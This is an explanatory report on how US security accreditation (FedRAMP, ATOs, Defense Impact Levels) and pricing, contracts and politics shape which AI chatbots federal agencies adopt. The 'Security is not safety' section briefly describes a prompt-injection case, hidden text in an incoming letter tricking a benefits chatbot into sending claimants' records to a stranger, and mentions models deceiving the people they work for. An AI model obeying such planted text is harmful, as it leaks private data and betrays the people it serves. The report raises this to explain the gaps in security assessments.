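# How security accreditation shapes which AI systems governments use

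## How a government approves a computer system for use

Security accreditation is the formal decision that a computer system is secure enough to hold a given kind of government data. Officials make this decision about email, payroll software and cloud storage, and now also about chatbots and other services that run on large AI models. An office generally may not put official data into a product that lacks accreditation, however good or cheap the product is. The United States relies mainly on two schemes. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses cloud services (software and computing power that customers rent over the internet) so that many agencies can reuse the result. The Defense Department adds its own scale, the Impact Levels, for military data.

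FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government's AI age?* reported that FedRAMP approval might be the biggest hurdle for a vendor that wants to sell to the US government. A trade-group official told the outlet that an approval "really becomes a license to participate". What the approval consists of has a large effect on whether it steers government AI use towards the firms that get it first, and whether it could also include some test of how their models behave.

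### The official who accepts the risk

U.S. federal agencies approve computer systems under FISMA, an information security law that Congress passed in 2002 and rewrote in 2014. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section requires the head of each agency to protect its information in proportion to the harm that would result if someone read, changed, disrupted or destroyed it without permission. In practice, a senior executive called the authorizing official decides whether each system may operate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this authorization as a decision to let the system operate and to "explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, its assets and individuals, given an agreed set of safeguards. The signed decision is called an authorization to operate, or ATO.

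An ATO therefore records that a named person has taken responsibility for a risk. Officials routinely sign despite known weaknesses, so an ATO does not mean the system is free of security flaws. It also covers only one agency. Circular A-130, a standing instruction from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires each agency to authorize its own systems, and FedRAMP tells agencies that the first agency to approve a product has not accepted the risk for the whole government.

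How much protection a system needs depends on how much harm a breach would cause, and federal standards sort systems into three levels on that basis. A loss of data or service would have a limited adverse effect on the agency or on individuals at the Low level, a serious effect at Moderate, and a severe or catastrophic effect at High. Law enforcement, emergency services and health systems are the usual examples of High.

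The level then determines which controls apply. A control is a single security requirement from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. Control AC-7, for instance, deals with failed logins. The Defense Department's setting for it, in the Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA) *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), allows users with special privileges three failed attempts, after which an administrator must unlock the account. Other controls cover staff screening, encryption of stored data or the country where the servers are located. *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, lists roughly 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. It also cites a Government Accountability Office finding that about 76 percent of the FedRAMP approvals in use at the 24 largest agencies in April 2023 were Moderate and 17 percent were High.

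Since July 2026, FedRAMP has used letters for its own version of this scale. Class B replaces Low, Class C replaces Moderate and Class D replaces High, while Class A is a new entry tier for providers working toward a higher one, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The letter indicates how much evidence a provider supplies and how rigorous that evidence is. Agencies still have to rate their own systems Low, Moderate or High.

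### From sponsor to signature

Once agencies began renting software, FISMA required every agency that wanted the same cloud service to examine the same data centres and code. FedRAMP, which dates from 2011, is meant to do that examination once. Congress wrote it into law in 2022 and, as OMB's *FedRAMP Policy Memo* recounts, placed it within the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying. FedRAMP covers cloud services that handle unclassified information. It doesn't cover a system that one agency runs only for itself on a rented cloud, and it may not cover AI that comes installed on a device, but both can still need an ATO.

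Practitioners call the traditional route Rev5, after the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue. It runs like this:

1. The vendor finds a sponsor, an agency that wants the product enough to go first. The agency notifies FedRAMP that it has begun, and FedRAMP shows the service in its public Marketplace as in process.
2. The vendor draws the authorization boundary, which is the line around every component that handles federal information or could affect its security. It then writes a system security plan that explains how it meets each control inside the line. For a Moderate service that means working through 323 of them.
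3. A third-party assessor, an accredited firm that the vendor normally pays, checks whether the plan is true. Its staff read the documents, scan for vulnerabilities, try to break in and write a security assessment report. Weaknesses that remain go onto a dated list of repairs, the plan of action and milestones.
4. The sponsor's security staff read the whole package. If it is unclear or inconsistent they send it back, sometimes with a demand for more testing. Once they are satisfied, the authorizing official signs an ATO for that agency's use.
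5. FedRAMP reviews the package to make sure that other agencies can rely on it. FedRAMP aims to finish this step in under 30 days if the package is truly complete. The service then becomes FedRAMP Certified.
6. Monitoring begins and does not end. The vendor reports its outstanding weaknesses every month, asks before making significant changes and undergoes a fresh assessment every year. Each customer agency has to review the results for itself.
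7. A second agency requests the package, reads it, decides whether the risk suits its own purposes and signs its own ATO.

The sponsor signs before FedRAMP does, so a vendor has needed a willing first customer to start. The 2026 rules remove the need for a sponsor at Classes A to C but keep it at Class D, according to Elevate Consult. As FedRAMP explains in *What's Changing in 2026*, it will also stop accepting new Rev5 applicants on 11 June 2027 in favour of FedRAMP 20x, a faster route that relies on automated evidence.

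Two of the changes in that document respond to problems with the old system. FedRAMP has abolished the plan of action and milestones, on the ground that providers mostly used it to live with weaknesses for long periods, and now asks for a frank list of accepted weaknesses instead. It has also replaced the phrase "FedRAMP authorization" with "FedRAMP Certification", because too many people inside and outside government believed that the authorization was a blanket acceptance of risk for every agency.

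FedRAMP certifies a cloud service, and each agency then authorizes its own use of it. FedRAMP tells agencies not to simply authorize the cloud service itself. Suppose a benefits office wants a chatbot to help draft letters to claimants. Its official authorizes the letter-drafting system, which uses the chatbot as an outside service. The office must decide what claimant data staff may enter, connect the chatbot to its own login system, make sure the logs reach its security team, train people and document all this. It should take the evidence for the vendor's side from the FedRAMP package rather than repeat the work. FedRAMP warns that running the project as a pilot does not waive authorization, privacy or records requirements.

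FedRAMP's powers are narrower than its reputation suggests. It says it does not determine that a provider is "secure enough" for government, and it signs no contracts with vendors. If a company ignores a request to fix something, FedRAMP's only penalty is to revoke the certification. Its claim not to judge whether providers are secure enough is in some tension with OMB's 2024 policy, under which agency officials determine acceptable risk for their agencies and the FedRAMP Director determines acceptable risk for what may carry the FedRAMP name. FedRAMP therefore does decide which services to list, though agencies don't have to use them.

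The lawyers Green and Hahm (2026) question whether the agency makes the real decision. They argue in *Agentic AI in Government Innovation* that FedRAMP's evolution centralizes judgements about risk, reliability and security before agencies understand the limits of a proposed use. They are wrong about the written rules, which require each agency to make its own judgement about its own use. But they may well be right about what happens in practice, because a busy security office that receives a thick certified package has a strong incentive to read it quickly and sign, though how often this happens is an empirical question.

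### Impact Levels, and the level that is not on the scale

Cloud services that handle military data must meet a second layer of requirements. The Defense Department grades these services by Impact Level, which combines the sensitivity of the information with the damage a breach would do. DISA writes the requirements and approves the providers. The numbering skips 1 and 3 because DISA merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported.

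| Level | Information | FedRAMP baseline underneath | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified, with no special handling rules | Moderate | The provider's ordinary internet connection |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Moderate or High | Through a Defense Department access point |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection; unclassified national security systems | High | Through a Defense Department access point |
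| IL6 | Classified, up to Secret | High | Government-only clouds, standalone or on Secret networks |

"Controlled unclassified information" means material that is not secret but that law or policy restricts, such as personnel records or technical drawings. The department adds its own controls and stricter settings to the FedRAMP baseline. From IL4 upwards, for example, administrators must be US citizens, nationals or "U.S. persons", and data and systems must stay in places under US jurisdiction. An AI company with engineers in several countries may find the staffing rule harder to meet than any technical one.

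Approval again has two parts. DISA grants the provider a provisional authorization, which confirms that its cloud meets the requirements for a given level. Then the mission owner, DISA's term for the programme manager who wants to use the cloud, must get an ATO for the particular system from an authorizing official. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes its provisional authorization as a reusable certification that shortens the mission owner's work. Like a FedRAMP certification on the civilian side, it saves work, but an official must still sign the ATO.

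On 1 May 2026 the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with AI companies, eight by the end of the day, to put their products on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* identifies those networks as Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. But the published scale has no level 7. DISA's guide of January 2025 lists levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and leaves missions above Secret to other policies. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a vendor's summary of the December 2025 edition, still lists four levels. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) says only that it supports "highly restricted data". The most likely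 explanation is that officials have informally extended the numbering to cover everything above Secret.

FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, so classified systems go through a separate process. FISMA's *National security systems* section in the U.S. Code makes the head of each agency that operates such a system responsible for protecting it. For missions above Secret, DISA's *Cloud Computing SRG v1r3* (2017) referred readers to Defense Department and intelligence agency policies, and noted that the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds at those levels. A reader can therefore look up the controls that IL5 requires but can't check a claim of "IL7" approval the same way, because no list of controls has been published under that name.

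The May announcement also fell short of an ATO. The department's text describes agreements under which the companies "will provide resources to deploy", although Breaking Defense wrote that the eight companies' AIs "are now approved" for these networks. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some companies were still finalizing details, and the department gave no date for users to get the models. Someone would still have to authorize each system that uses them.

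### Three ways in for one chatbot

Few vendors prove every control themselves, because a service that runs on already approved infrastructure can inherit that infrastructure's controls. For example, a software company that rents space in an approved data centre can cite the data centre's evidence for its guards, locked cages and tested fire system.

Cloud.gov, a hosting platform that GSA runs for other agencies, secures the network, hardens servers and monitors the infrastructure. According to its *Security Compliance Overview*, the customer remains responsible for secure coding, application logins, data handling and response to incidents inside the application. According to Cloud.gov's *FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process*, the platform fully owns about 155 of the 323 Moderate controls and shares another 98 with the customer, which leaves about 70 for the customer alone. The same guide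 gives the portion that agencies can inherit or share as about 60 percent, but its own counts come to 78 percent. Knox Systems, which sells space on an approved platform, advertises 60 to 80 percent.

DISA reminds mission owners that their systems inherit the cloud's residual risk as well as its security controls, so a flaw in a popular platform affects every system built on it.

Anthropic's chatbot Claude shows how approval works for AI, because the company has pursued all the main routes at once. Anthropic's *Claude for government* lists the approvals for each product.

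The most direct route is for the vendor to get its own approval. The vendor draws a boundary around its whole service and is responsible for everything inside it, including the application, the servers that run the model, its employees' access, the logs and the response to a breach. It inherits only the controls that come with the hosting it rents. An agency that buys the product then inherits the vendor's controls and remains responsible for its own accounts, settings and data. Anthropic is seeking a Moderate approval of this kind for Claude Enterprise, its standard business product, and describes the approval as "in process" with no confirmed date. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface had achieved Moderate through FedRAMP 20x. The approved product is a separate version that lacks some features, and ChatGPT on that version supports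 only the basic chat mode, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*.

The vendor can also put its model inside a large cloud that already has approval. Agencies can call Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers many companies' models, in Amazon's government region, or through Google's equivalent, Vertex AI. The boundary then belongs to Amazon or Google, which must prove the security of the data centres, the network, the encryption and the software that serves the model. The agency inherits those protections. Anthropic needs no certification of its own. It reasons that FedRAMP and the Impact Levels apply to cloud services, whereas a model is a software component that runs within one. But the agency has to build or buy the rest of the system, and it is responsible for the user interface, the logins, the instructions given to the model and the records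 kept. Amazon authorizes each new model separately in its government region.

The third route is for a vendor to run its product on a platform that another company has already had approved. Claude for Government, an application with chat and coding tools, runs on FedStart, a platform from the data-analysis company Palantir, inside Palantir's High boundary. Agencies have to look for it under Palantir's name in the FedRAMP Marketplace. Anthropic inherits the platform's controls and remains responsible for its own application, roughly as a Cloud.gov customer does. The platform can in turn run on a third company's cloud. When Palantir and Anthropic announced the arrangement in April 2025, FedScoop reported that Google's cloud would host the application, which would put Palantir's platform on Google's machines. DISA's 2017 guide covered such stacks. Its requirements apply to every company involved,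 but the one that holds the government contract is responsible for the whole stack.

These routes determine which data a product may handle, even when the underlying model is much the same. Anthropic lists Claude Enterprise as having no FedRAMP approval, Claude for Government as approved for High but not IL5, and Claude through Amazon's government region as approved for both. Separate Amazon regions cover Secret and Top Secret work. The FedStart announcement of April 2025 included a promise of High and IL5 "standards", so a platform's approvals evidently do not all carry over to every product on it. A buyer has to check the product, host and region together. Approval also does not guarantee that an agency may buy a product. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, which keeps Claude out of direct use on the department's contracts regardless of any Impact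 Level.

### Security is not safety

The whole process is a security assessment, which covers whether the wrong people could read, alter or destroy government data and whether the service will stay up. Brian Conrad, a former acting director of FedRAMP, told FedScoop that the process looks at whether protections for federal data are in place and does not check whether the software works as intended. A safety evaluation examines how an AI model behaves, such as whether a user can talk it out of its rules, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether it will help someone make a weapon. The benefits office's chatbot could wrongly tell a claimant that she has no right of appeal even if its encryption, administrator screening and logs all worked perfectly. The two kinds of assessment do overlap in places. If hidden text in an incoming letter can trick the model into sending claimants'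 records to a stranger, that is both a fault in the model's behaviour and a data breach, and a security assessor who tests only the servers and logins would probably miss it.

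## The case that the first approved vendors win

Some of the people who know FedRAMP best think that, besides screening products, it determines who supplies the government, because agencies buy from vendors that already hold an approval, keep buying from them, and seldom see what others would have offered. If they are right, the order in which companies finish their security paperwork largely determines which AI models civil servants use.

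As early as 2015, Joe Paiva, the chief information officer of the International Trade Administration, worried that FedRAMP was becoming "exclusionary" as agencies flocked to certified providers, according to Nextgov's *FedRAMP* (2015). Ten years later, FedScoop reported that FedRAMP's own director, Pete Waterman, called the process "so expensive and burdensome right now that most companies never consider it". FSCAC, the committee that advises GSA on cloud security, wrote in a 2024 draft that complex and costly compliance limits competition and reduces the diversity of services.

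In *FedRAMP Is filtering out innovation, not just risk*, Irina Denisenko (2026) argues that a program manager choosing between an approved product and an unapproved one will almost always take the approved one, even if the other is technically better. She gives no count of such decisions. She accepts that agencies can't take on unverified systems, but objects that approval has also become a "capitalization filter", which lets through the firms that can fund 18 months of compliance work before they earn any federal revenue. Denisenko runs Knox Systems, whose platform business profits from the problem she describes.

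### From approval to lock-in

The argument is that the first approved vendors win because accreditation has a large fixed cost, vendors must wait in a queue and find a sponsor, an approved cloud gives a head start, and a product is expensive to leave once people depend on it.

A vendor pays most of the cost of approval before it sells anything, and pays roughly the same whether it ends up with one agency or fifty. *Cloud Security*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives estimates from eight vendors, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The low figures probably understate the cost. One vendor's $367,000 covered only its third-party assessor, while a small business that also counted labour, contractors and changes to its infrastructure reached $3 million. Several vendors had to re-engineer services they had built for commercial customers. FedRAMP (2025) concedes that its requirements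 had effectively forced companies to make separate government versions, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. A large company can spread these costs over many federal customers, but a start-up with one interested agency can't, so it may never apply. If it doesn't, it won't appear in any backlog or statistics.

Vendors that do apply have to wait. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025, about a year before its own approval, that FedRAMP took 12 to 18 months, against a commercial standard of one to three. The wait favours the early firms because Microsoft, Google and Amazon had approved clouds before they had chatbots to run on them, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to start from nothing. Established vendors also wait for approval of new services, but they can sell their approved products in the meantime. Peter Guerra of Oracle, which has such products, told FedScoop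 that the AI services his company adds for commercial customers must then wait for FedRAMP.

OpenAI's proposed remedy was a faster approval track for AI tools. One suggested criterion was that the vendor have its own model ranked in the top 20 on a recognised benchmark. That would have replaced one barrier with another that OpenAI could pass easily but a small specialist firm might not.

Agencies have a good reason to let another agency sponsor a service first. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that sponsorship cost it about $380,000 per service, or some $10 million for the 27 services it sponsored between 2020 and 2022. An agency that waits can reuse the finished security package for much less. Four vendors told GAO that agencies wanted their services but did not want to sponsor them. A vendor therefore needs an agency willing to do work that other agencies will reuse, and a company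 with long-standing government contracts is better placed to find one. A vendor can also lose a potential sponsor. Officials at USAID, the foreign aid agency, discussed sponsoring OpenAI before the administration effectively shut the agency down, according to FedScoop.

The 2026 rules weaken this part of the argument because they no longer require a sponsor for Classes A to C. But demand from existing customers still counted in FedRAMP's fast track for AI, which required vendors to show FedRAMP demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the CIO Council, a body of federal technology chiefs.

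A model on an approved cloud avoids much of this. Software takes less time to accredit if it inherits controls from approved infrastructure, according to Security Boulevard (2024), a trade site. Gordon Bitko, of a trade group that represents OpenAI and Anthropic, told FedScoop that a model company does best to find someone else to provide the infrastructure. OpenAI did so through Microsoft, and Anthropic through Amazon and Palantir. The worry is that the host then chooses which models to carry, and it may sell its own beside them, as Google does with Gemini. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in the AI industry generally, a few firms that control something others need can set the terms of access.

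It's less clear that hosting narrows the choice of models. Microsoft told FedScoop that its platform gave the government access to more than 1,800 of them. Inheritance probably concentrates the market for hosts much more than the market for models. A small lab may do better by getting onto an approved cloud than by seeking its own approval.

By the time a rival arrives, staff have learned the first product and programmers have connected other software to it. NetChoice (2023), a technology trade group, cites an agency that was willing to pay $112 million more for Microsoft Office than for Google's equivalent because it thought switching would cost even more. ProPublica sees the same danger in deals that offered agencies ChatGPT for $1 and Gemini for 47 cents, since renewals can be expensive. Buying from several vendors would help, but 11 of the 24 large agencies surveyed for GAO's *Cloud Computing*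 (2026) reported difficulty doing so, and 15 found it hard to obtain FedRAMP-approved services.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said in May 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he couldn't easily turn on other models in its classified systems, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). The vendor was Anthropic, whose Claude had been the only model authorized in classified settings until early that year, Fortune (2026) reported.

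### A small model of delay

A short calculation shows how a late approval and the cost of leaving work together. All the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose an agency can use a tool that already has approval and is worth 8 a month to it. A better tool would be worth 10 a month but has no approval yet. Moving from one to the other costs 40, once, for retraining staff and rewriting software, and the agency plans over 36 months. When the better tool gets its approval, the agency gains 2 for each month that remains, so it switches only if

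(10 − 8) × (36 − delay) > 40

The agency must use the better tool for 20 months before the gains make up for switching. If that tool is approved more than 16 months after the first, fewer than 20 months remain and the agency never switches. With a delay of 12 months, the gain is 48 and the agency switches. With a delay of 18 months, the gain is 36 and it doesn't. FedRAMP approval is usually estimated to take 12 to 18 months, so if the rival applies on the day the first tool is approved, its own approval could come early enough for the agency to switch or too late.

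The cost of leaving matters as much as the delay:

| Cost of switching | Months needed to repay it | The agency switches if the delay is |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | under 26 months |
| 40 | 20 | under 16 months |
| 60 | 30 | under 6 months |
| 80 | 40 | never, even with no delay |

An agency that stays with the first tool at month 18 is behaving sensibly, since it would lose 40 by moving and gain only 36. Had both tools been available from the start, it would have chosen the better one and got 360 over the period instead of 288. If the second tool arrives after 12 months and the agency switches, it still ends up with only 296, which is 96 from the first tool and 240 from the second, less the 40 for moving. Faster approval can therefore be worth a good deal even where agencies eventually adopt the better product.

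The result depends heavily on the 36 months, however. At the renewal, another 36 months with the better tool would bring the agency 72 for a cost of 40, so it would switch. It would keep the first tool only if the cost of leaving grew with use. If that cost rose by 1 a month, it would reach 76 by the renewal and the agency would stay. The cost probably grows little in an office whose staff type questions into a chat window, but it may grow a lot in one that has wired a model into its case files or its classified networks.

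Economists have studied the same comparison for an earlier generation of computers. Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, modelled two suppliers with different costs and a set of offices already tied to one or the other. An office that chooses for itself changes supplier only if the price difference exceeds its switching cost, so its current supplier can charge more. Cabral and Greenstein asked whether the government should instead ignore switching costs and always take the lowest bid, as many people believed GSA did in the 1970s. They found that it should when few offices are tied to the more expensive supplier. Under this rule, some offices make moves that cost more than they save, but the cheaper supplier can no longer add its customers' switching costs to its price. In one example, with half the offices tied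 to each supplier, the government did best by counting about a fifth of the switching cost.

So a government that buys AI could resist lock-in by changing how it scores bids, but only if a second bidder has approval. While rivals are still waiting, the approval queue therefore matters more than the price formula.

### What would count against it

If approval determines which suppliers agencies use, the products approved first should be used most. Records showing that agencies mostly used products approved late, while earlier rivals went unused, would refute this. Heavier use of the early products would not confirm it, because an agency that sponsors a product for approval is also a customer. Products that agencies already want find sponsors sooner, so popularity could explain both the early approval and the heavy use.

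Delays unrelated to demand would make a better test. FedRAMP's Joint Authorization Board, which reviewed some vendors in place of a sponsor, shut down unexpectedly for nearly a year. If the vendors it delayed later did as well as similar ones approved just before the shutdown, the timing of approval can't matter much.

Testing the claim that approval screens out vendors with less capital requires different data. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, wanted Congress to require FedRAMP to track approval times for vendors of different sizes. Public figures are limited. FedRAMP (2018) counted over 30 percent of its providers as small businesses. In Route Fifty's *FedRAMP, StateRAMP cultivate small biz providers* (2023), FedRAMP's acting director put the share at around 10 percent of almost 300 companies. A drop that large would support the critics' claim, but the two counts may use different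 definitions.

If this argument is right, early leads should also last. A rival that was approved later and still overtook the first product, within one contract or at the first renewal, would be strong evidence against it. The Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 already seem to be some evidence against it. Repeat purchases are weaker evidence for it than they seem, as Greenstein (1990) explains in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*. In a sample of more than 550 federal mainframe purchases from 1972 to 1983, agencies tended to choose their previous supplier again. Satisfied customers would do the same, and purchase records alone can't distinguish them from customers who found it too hard to switch.

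Greenstein addressed this by looking at compatibility. Many offices with old IBM machines had few compatible upgrades, and they often left IBM. Offices that could upgrade within IBM's newer line stayed about as often as other suppliers' customers did. For AI, a researcher could compare offices that reach several models through one platform with offices that built their software around a single product. If both groups stay with their first model equally long, switching costs aren't the reason they stay.

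The boldest prediction is that differences in safety don't change the outcome. Approval doesn't cover how a model behaves, so a safer model isn't approved any faster and costs no less to switch to. In the calculation above, safety could affect the result only through the monthly value. If an office rates two tools at 8 each without noticing that one is far safer, the gap between them is zero and the office won't switch, however short the delay.

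This prediction would be wrong if agencies dropped an approved model because it did badly in safety tests, or waited for a later one because it did well. A ban over contract terms would not count against it, because such a ban concerns what the vendor permits, not how its model performed. Finding that safety results had no effect on agencies' choices would prove little if the approved models all behaved much alike. A fair test needs two models with clearly different safety results, offered to the same buyers at the same level of approval.

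## The case that price, contracts and political decisions matter more

By the spring of 2026 most of the big American AI companies either had their own security approval or offered their products on an approved cloud. The highest cost estimate GAO collected, $3.7 million, is small for companies of this size. Perhaps any well-funded vendor can meet the security requirements eventually. If so, accreditation can't explain why an agency uses one company's chatbot and not another's, and the explanation would have to be the product's price, whether the agency has a contract to order it from, which companies the White House favours, and what conditions the vendor will accept.

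### The one-dollar deals

For years, resellers negotiated software prices with each agency separately. Under OneGov, a programme that GSA began in 2025, GSA negotiates with the software's maker on behalf of the whole government. On 6 August, GSA (2025) announced an agreement that let any federal agency have ChatGPT Enterprise for all its staff for $1. The offer ran for a year (OpenAI, *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* reports that the same product had been on federal contract at $191 per user per year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year.

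Anthropic and Google made similar offers the same month, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, followed in September. GSA also lists an offer from Perplexity, an AI search company.

| Product | Price in the first deal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | From October 2026, 50% off metered use for 27 months |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | Extended to the end of October 2026, then 40% off metered use |
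| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | Extended twice, now to 28 February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | First deal runs to March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | First deal runs to March 2027 |

FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. That total covers all the products together and doesn't measure how many people use them. GSA also credits the AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings across roughly 3.5 million employees, or $400 per employee. That is about twice the old yearly price of a ChatGPT seat, so the figure presumably combines several products. It probably also counts as savings the list price of tools that many agencies would never have bought.

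The first three deals were due to end on 30 September 2026, and a month before that neither GSA nor the vendors had published a plan for what would follow. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had told FedScoop the previous December that he didn't expect the renewal price to be $1. He was right, as OpenAI and Anthropic both moved agencies to metered pricing, which charges for the amount of text the model reads and writes. Neither requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can stop without penalty, but its bill now rises with use. The analyst firm Gartner warned that such costs are hard to predict, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Google has kept its old terms through short extensions, most recently for about three and a half months, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal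 for Gemini*.

Microsoft had already tried something similar with security software. After a run of cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked the big technology firms for help. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered its government customers a free security upgrade. ProPublica found that agencies that installed the upgrade had little choice but to pay the higher subscription after the free period, because moving to a competitor would be slow and expensive. A former Microsoft salesperson told the outlet that the plan was "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its only aim was to meet an urgent request from the administration. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft could have been responding to a real emergency while expecting agencies to pay once the trial ended.

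Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, expects the AI deals to lock agencies in too. She told a webinar in August 2026 that the lock-in is more behavioural than technical, because most people stay with a tool when switching is a nuisance. In a March 2026 paper, she argued that agencies' bargaining power "will not survive renewal".

The arithmetic that applied to late approval also applies to a free offer. Suppose two tools win approval on the same day, so that neither has a head start. They are worth 8 and 10 a month to an agency and each normally costs 3 a month, but the vendor of the weaker one gives it away for the first 18 months. An office that thinks only about this year's budget takes the free tool, because 8 is more than 10 − 3. When the free period ends, the better tool is ahead by 7 to 5, and 18 of the agency's 36 months remain. Moving costs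 40, as before, and

(7 − 5) × (36 − 18) = 36

so the agency stays. An 18-month approval delay gave exactly this result. Had the agency added up all 36 months at the start, it would have paid for the better tool, which comes to 252 against 234 for taking the free one and staying. The free offer traps only a buyer who plans a year at a time, which is how Congress funds most agencies.

GSA seems to have overlooked that a longer free period gives staff more time to build their work around the tool. With 12 free months instead of 18, the gain from moving is 48 and the agency leaves. GSA officials said in September 2025 that they were trying to extend the temporary deals so that agencies would not "see OEM creep within their infrastructure", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. (An OEM is the company that makes the product.) A longer deal does protect an agency from an early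 price rise. xAI's 18-month offer was the longest at the time.

Price explains very little about which of the five chatbots an agency used, though, because every company in the table charged a dollar or less. The 53-cent difference between Gemini and ChatGPT is too small to sway an agency. The deals may explain why agencies adopted chatbots so quickly, and why a small firm that can't afford to give its product away lost out.

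### The schedule and the purchasing memo

An agency also needs a lawful way to buy. Most AI purchases of this kind go through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products for which GSA has agreed prices and terms in advance. A vendor can hold a schedule contract itself or sell through a reseller that has one, such as Carahsoft. An agency then places an order without running a full competition. A schedule listing settles price and legal terms but does not mean an official has accepted the security risk.

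The best evidence that contracts matter more is probably FedRAMP's fast track for AI, announced in August 2025, because access to a contract helped determine which products were approved quickly. According to MeriTalk, the track was open only to products that were already on the schedule and whose makers could meet the 20x pilot requirements within two months. A product that was not on the schedule was excluded, however secure it was.

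Governments can sometimes acquire cheap products without the usual purchasing checks. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities, found that staff could acquire free or low-cost AI without the usual accountability measures, which apply only above a certain price. The sample leans towards large cities, and city rules differ from federal ones. Still, if an agency's own review depends on how much it spends, a price of $1 could reduce the scrutiny a product receives as well as save money.

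A White House memo from April 2025, OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, steers agencies towards AI developed and produced in the United States. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* traces this preference through several laws and orders. The memo also directs agencies to protect themselves from vendor lock-in through their contract terms, for instance on moving data to another supplier.

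GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause that cites the memo, included this kind of protection. It would have required vendors to use open data formats, avoid proprietary technology that creates dependence, and let agencies export everything, including conversation histories and uploaded documents, in a form that another system could rebuild. Vendors would also have had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with any major new model before withdrawing the old one.

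Terms like these would make it easier to leave a product, especially for an office that has loaded thousands of documents into it. They would do much less about the habits Tillipman describes, because staff can't learn to use a new chatbot from a file of old chats.

### Grok and the White House

Political choice is harder to measure than price or contracts, but the case of Grok is unusually well documented. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reports that staff from GSA and xAI met on 4 June 2025, and that an xAI service agreement on Carahsoft's website was marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". In July, shortly after Grok began posting antisemitic messages, xAI announced a government version and said it was on the GSA schedule. References to xAI's federal contract then disappeared from Carahsoft's site, and in August GSA added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its list of vendors,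 but not xAI. A GSA spokesperson said the agency was treating all companies equally and that a missing model should not be read as a final decision.

Later that month Wired published internal emails. In one, Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran GSA's buying arm, told staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". Carahsoft's contract changed that week, and by Friday agencies could order Grok 3 and Grok 4 from GSA's online shop, according to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*. The $0.42 deal followed on 25 September.

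The evidence is an official's account of what the White House wanted, and nobody has explained the reversal. But a security assessment could not have started and finished in those few days, so the state of xAI's paperwork was not the reason Grok came off the list and went back on.

The emails don't show whether any agency then used Grok. Gruenbaum could put it in the catalogue but could not make an authorizing official in another department accept the risk of running it. An official who knew where the order came from might still have found it harder to refuse.

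### Any lawful use

AI companies publish usage policies that forbid some lawful uses, so a government that agrees to such a policy lets the company set some of the limits. In early 2026 the Defense Department insisted on the right to use models for "all lawful purposes". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* gives this demand as the reported cause of the department's dispute with Anthropic. The department's agreements with eight other companies, announced in May, cover "lawful operational purposes", according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026). A company that refuses such terms can lose the work even if its product has every security approval.

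GSA tried to write the same demand into civilian contracts. In March 2026 it released for comment a draft clause that gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, but it did not require the vendor to retrain the model or change its weights, the numbers that training produces. So refusals learned in training could presumably stay, while a company rule or an added filter could not have blocked a lawful use.

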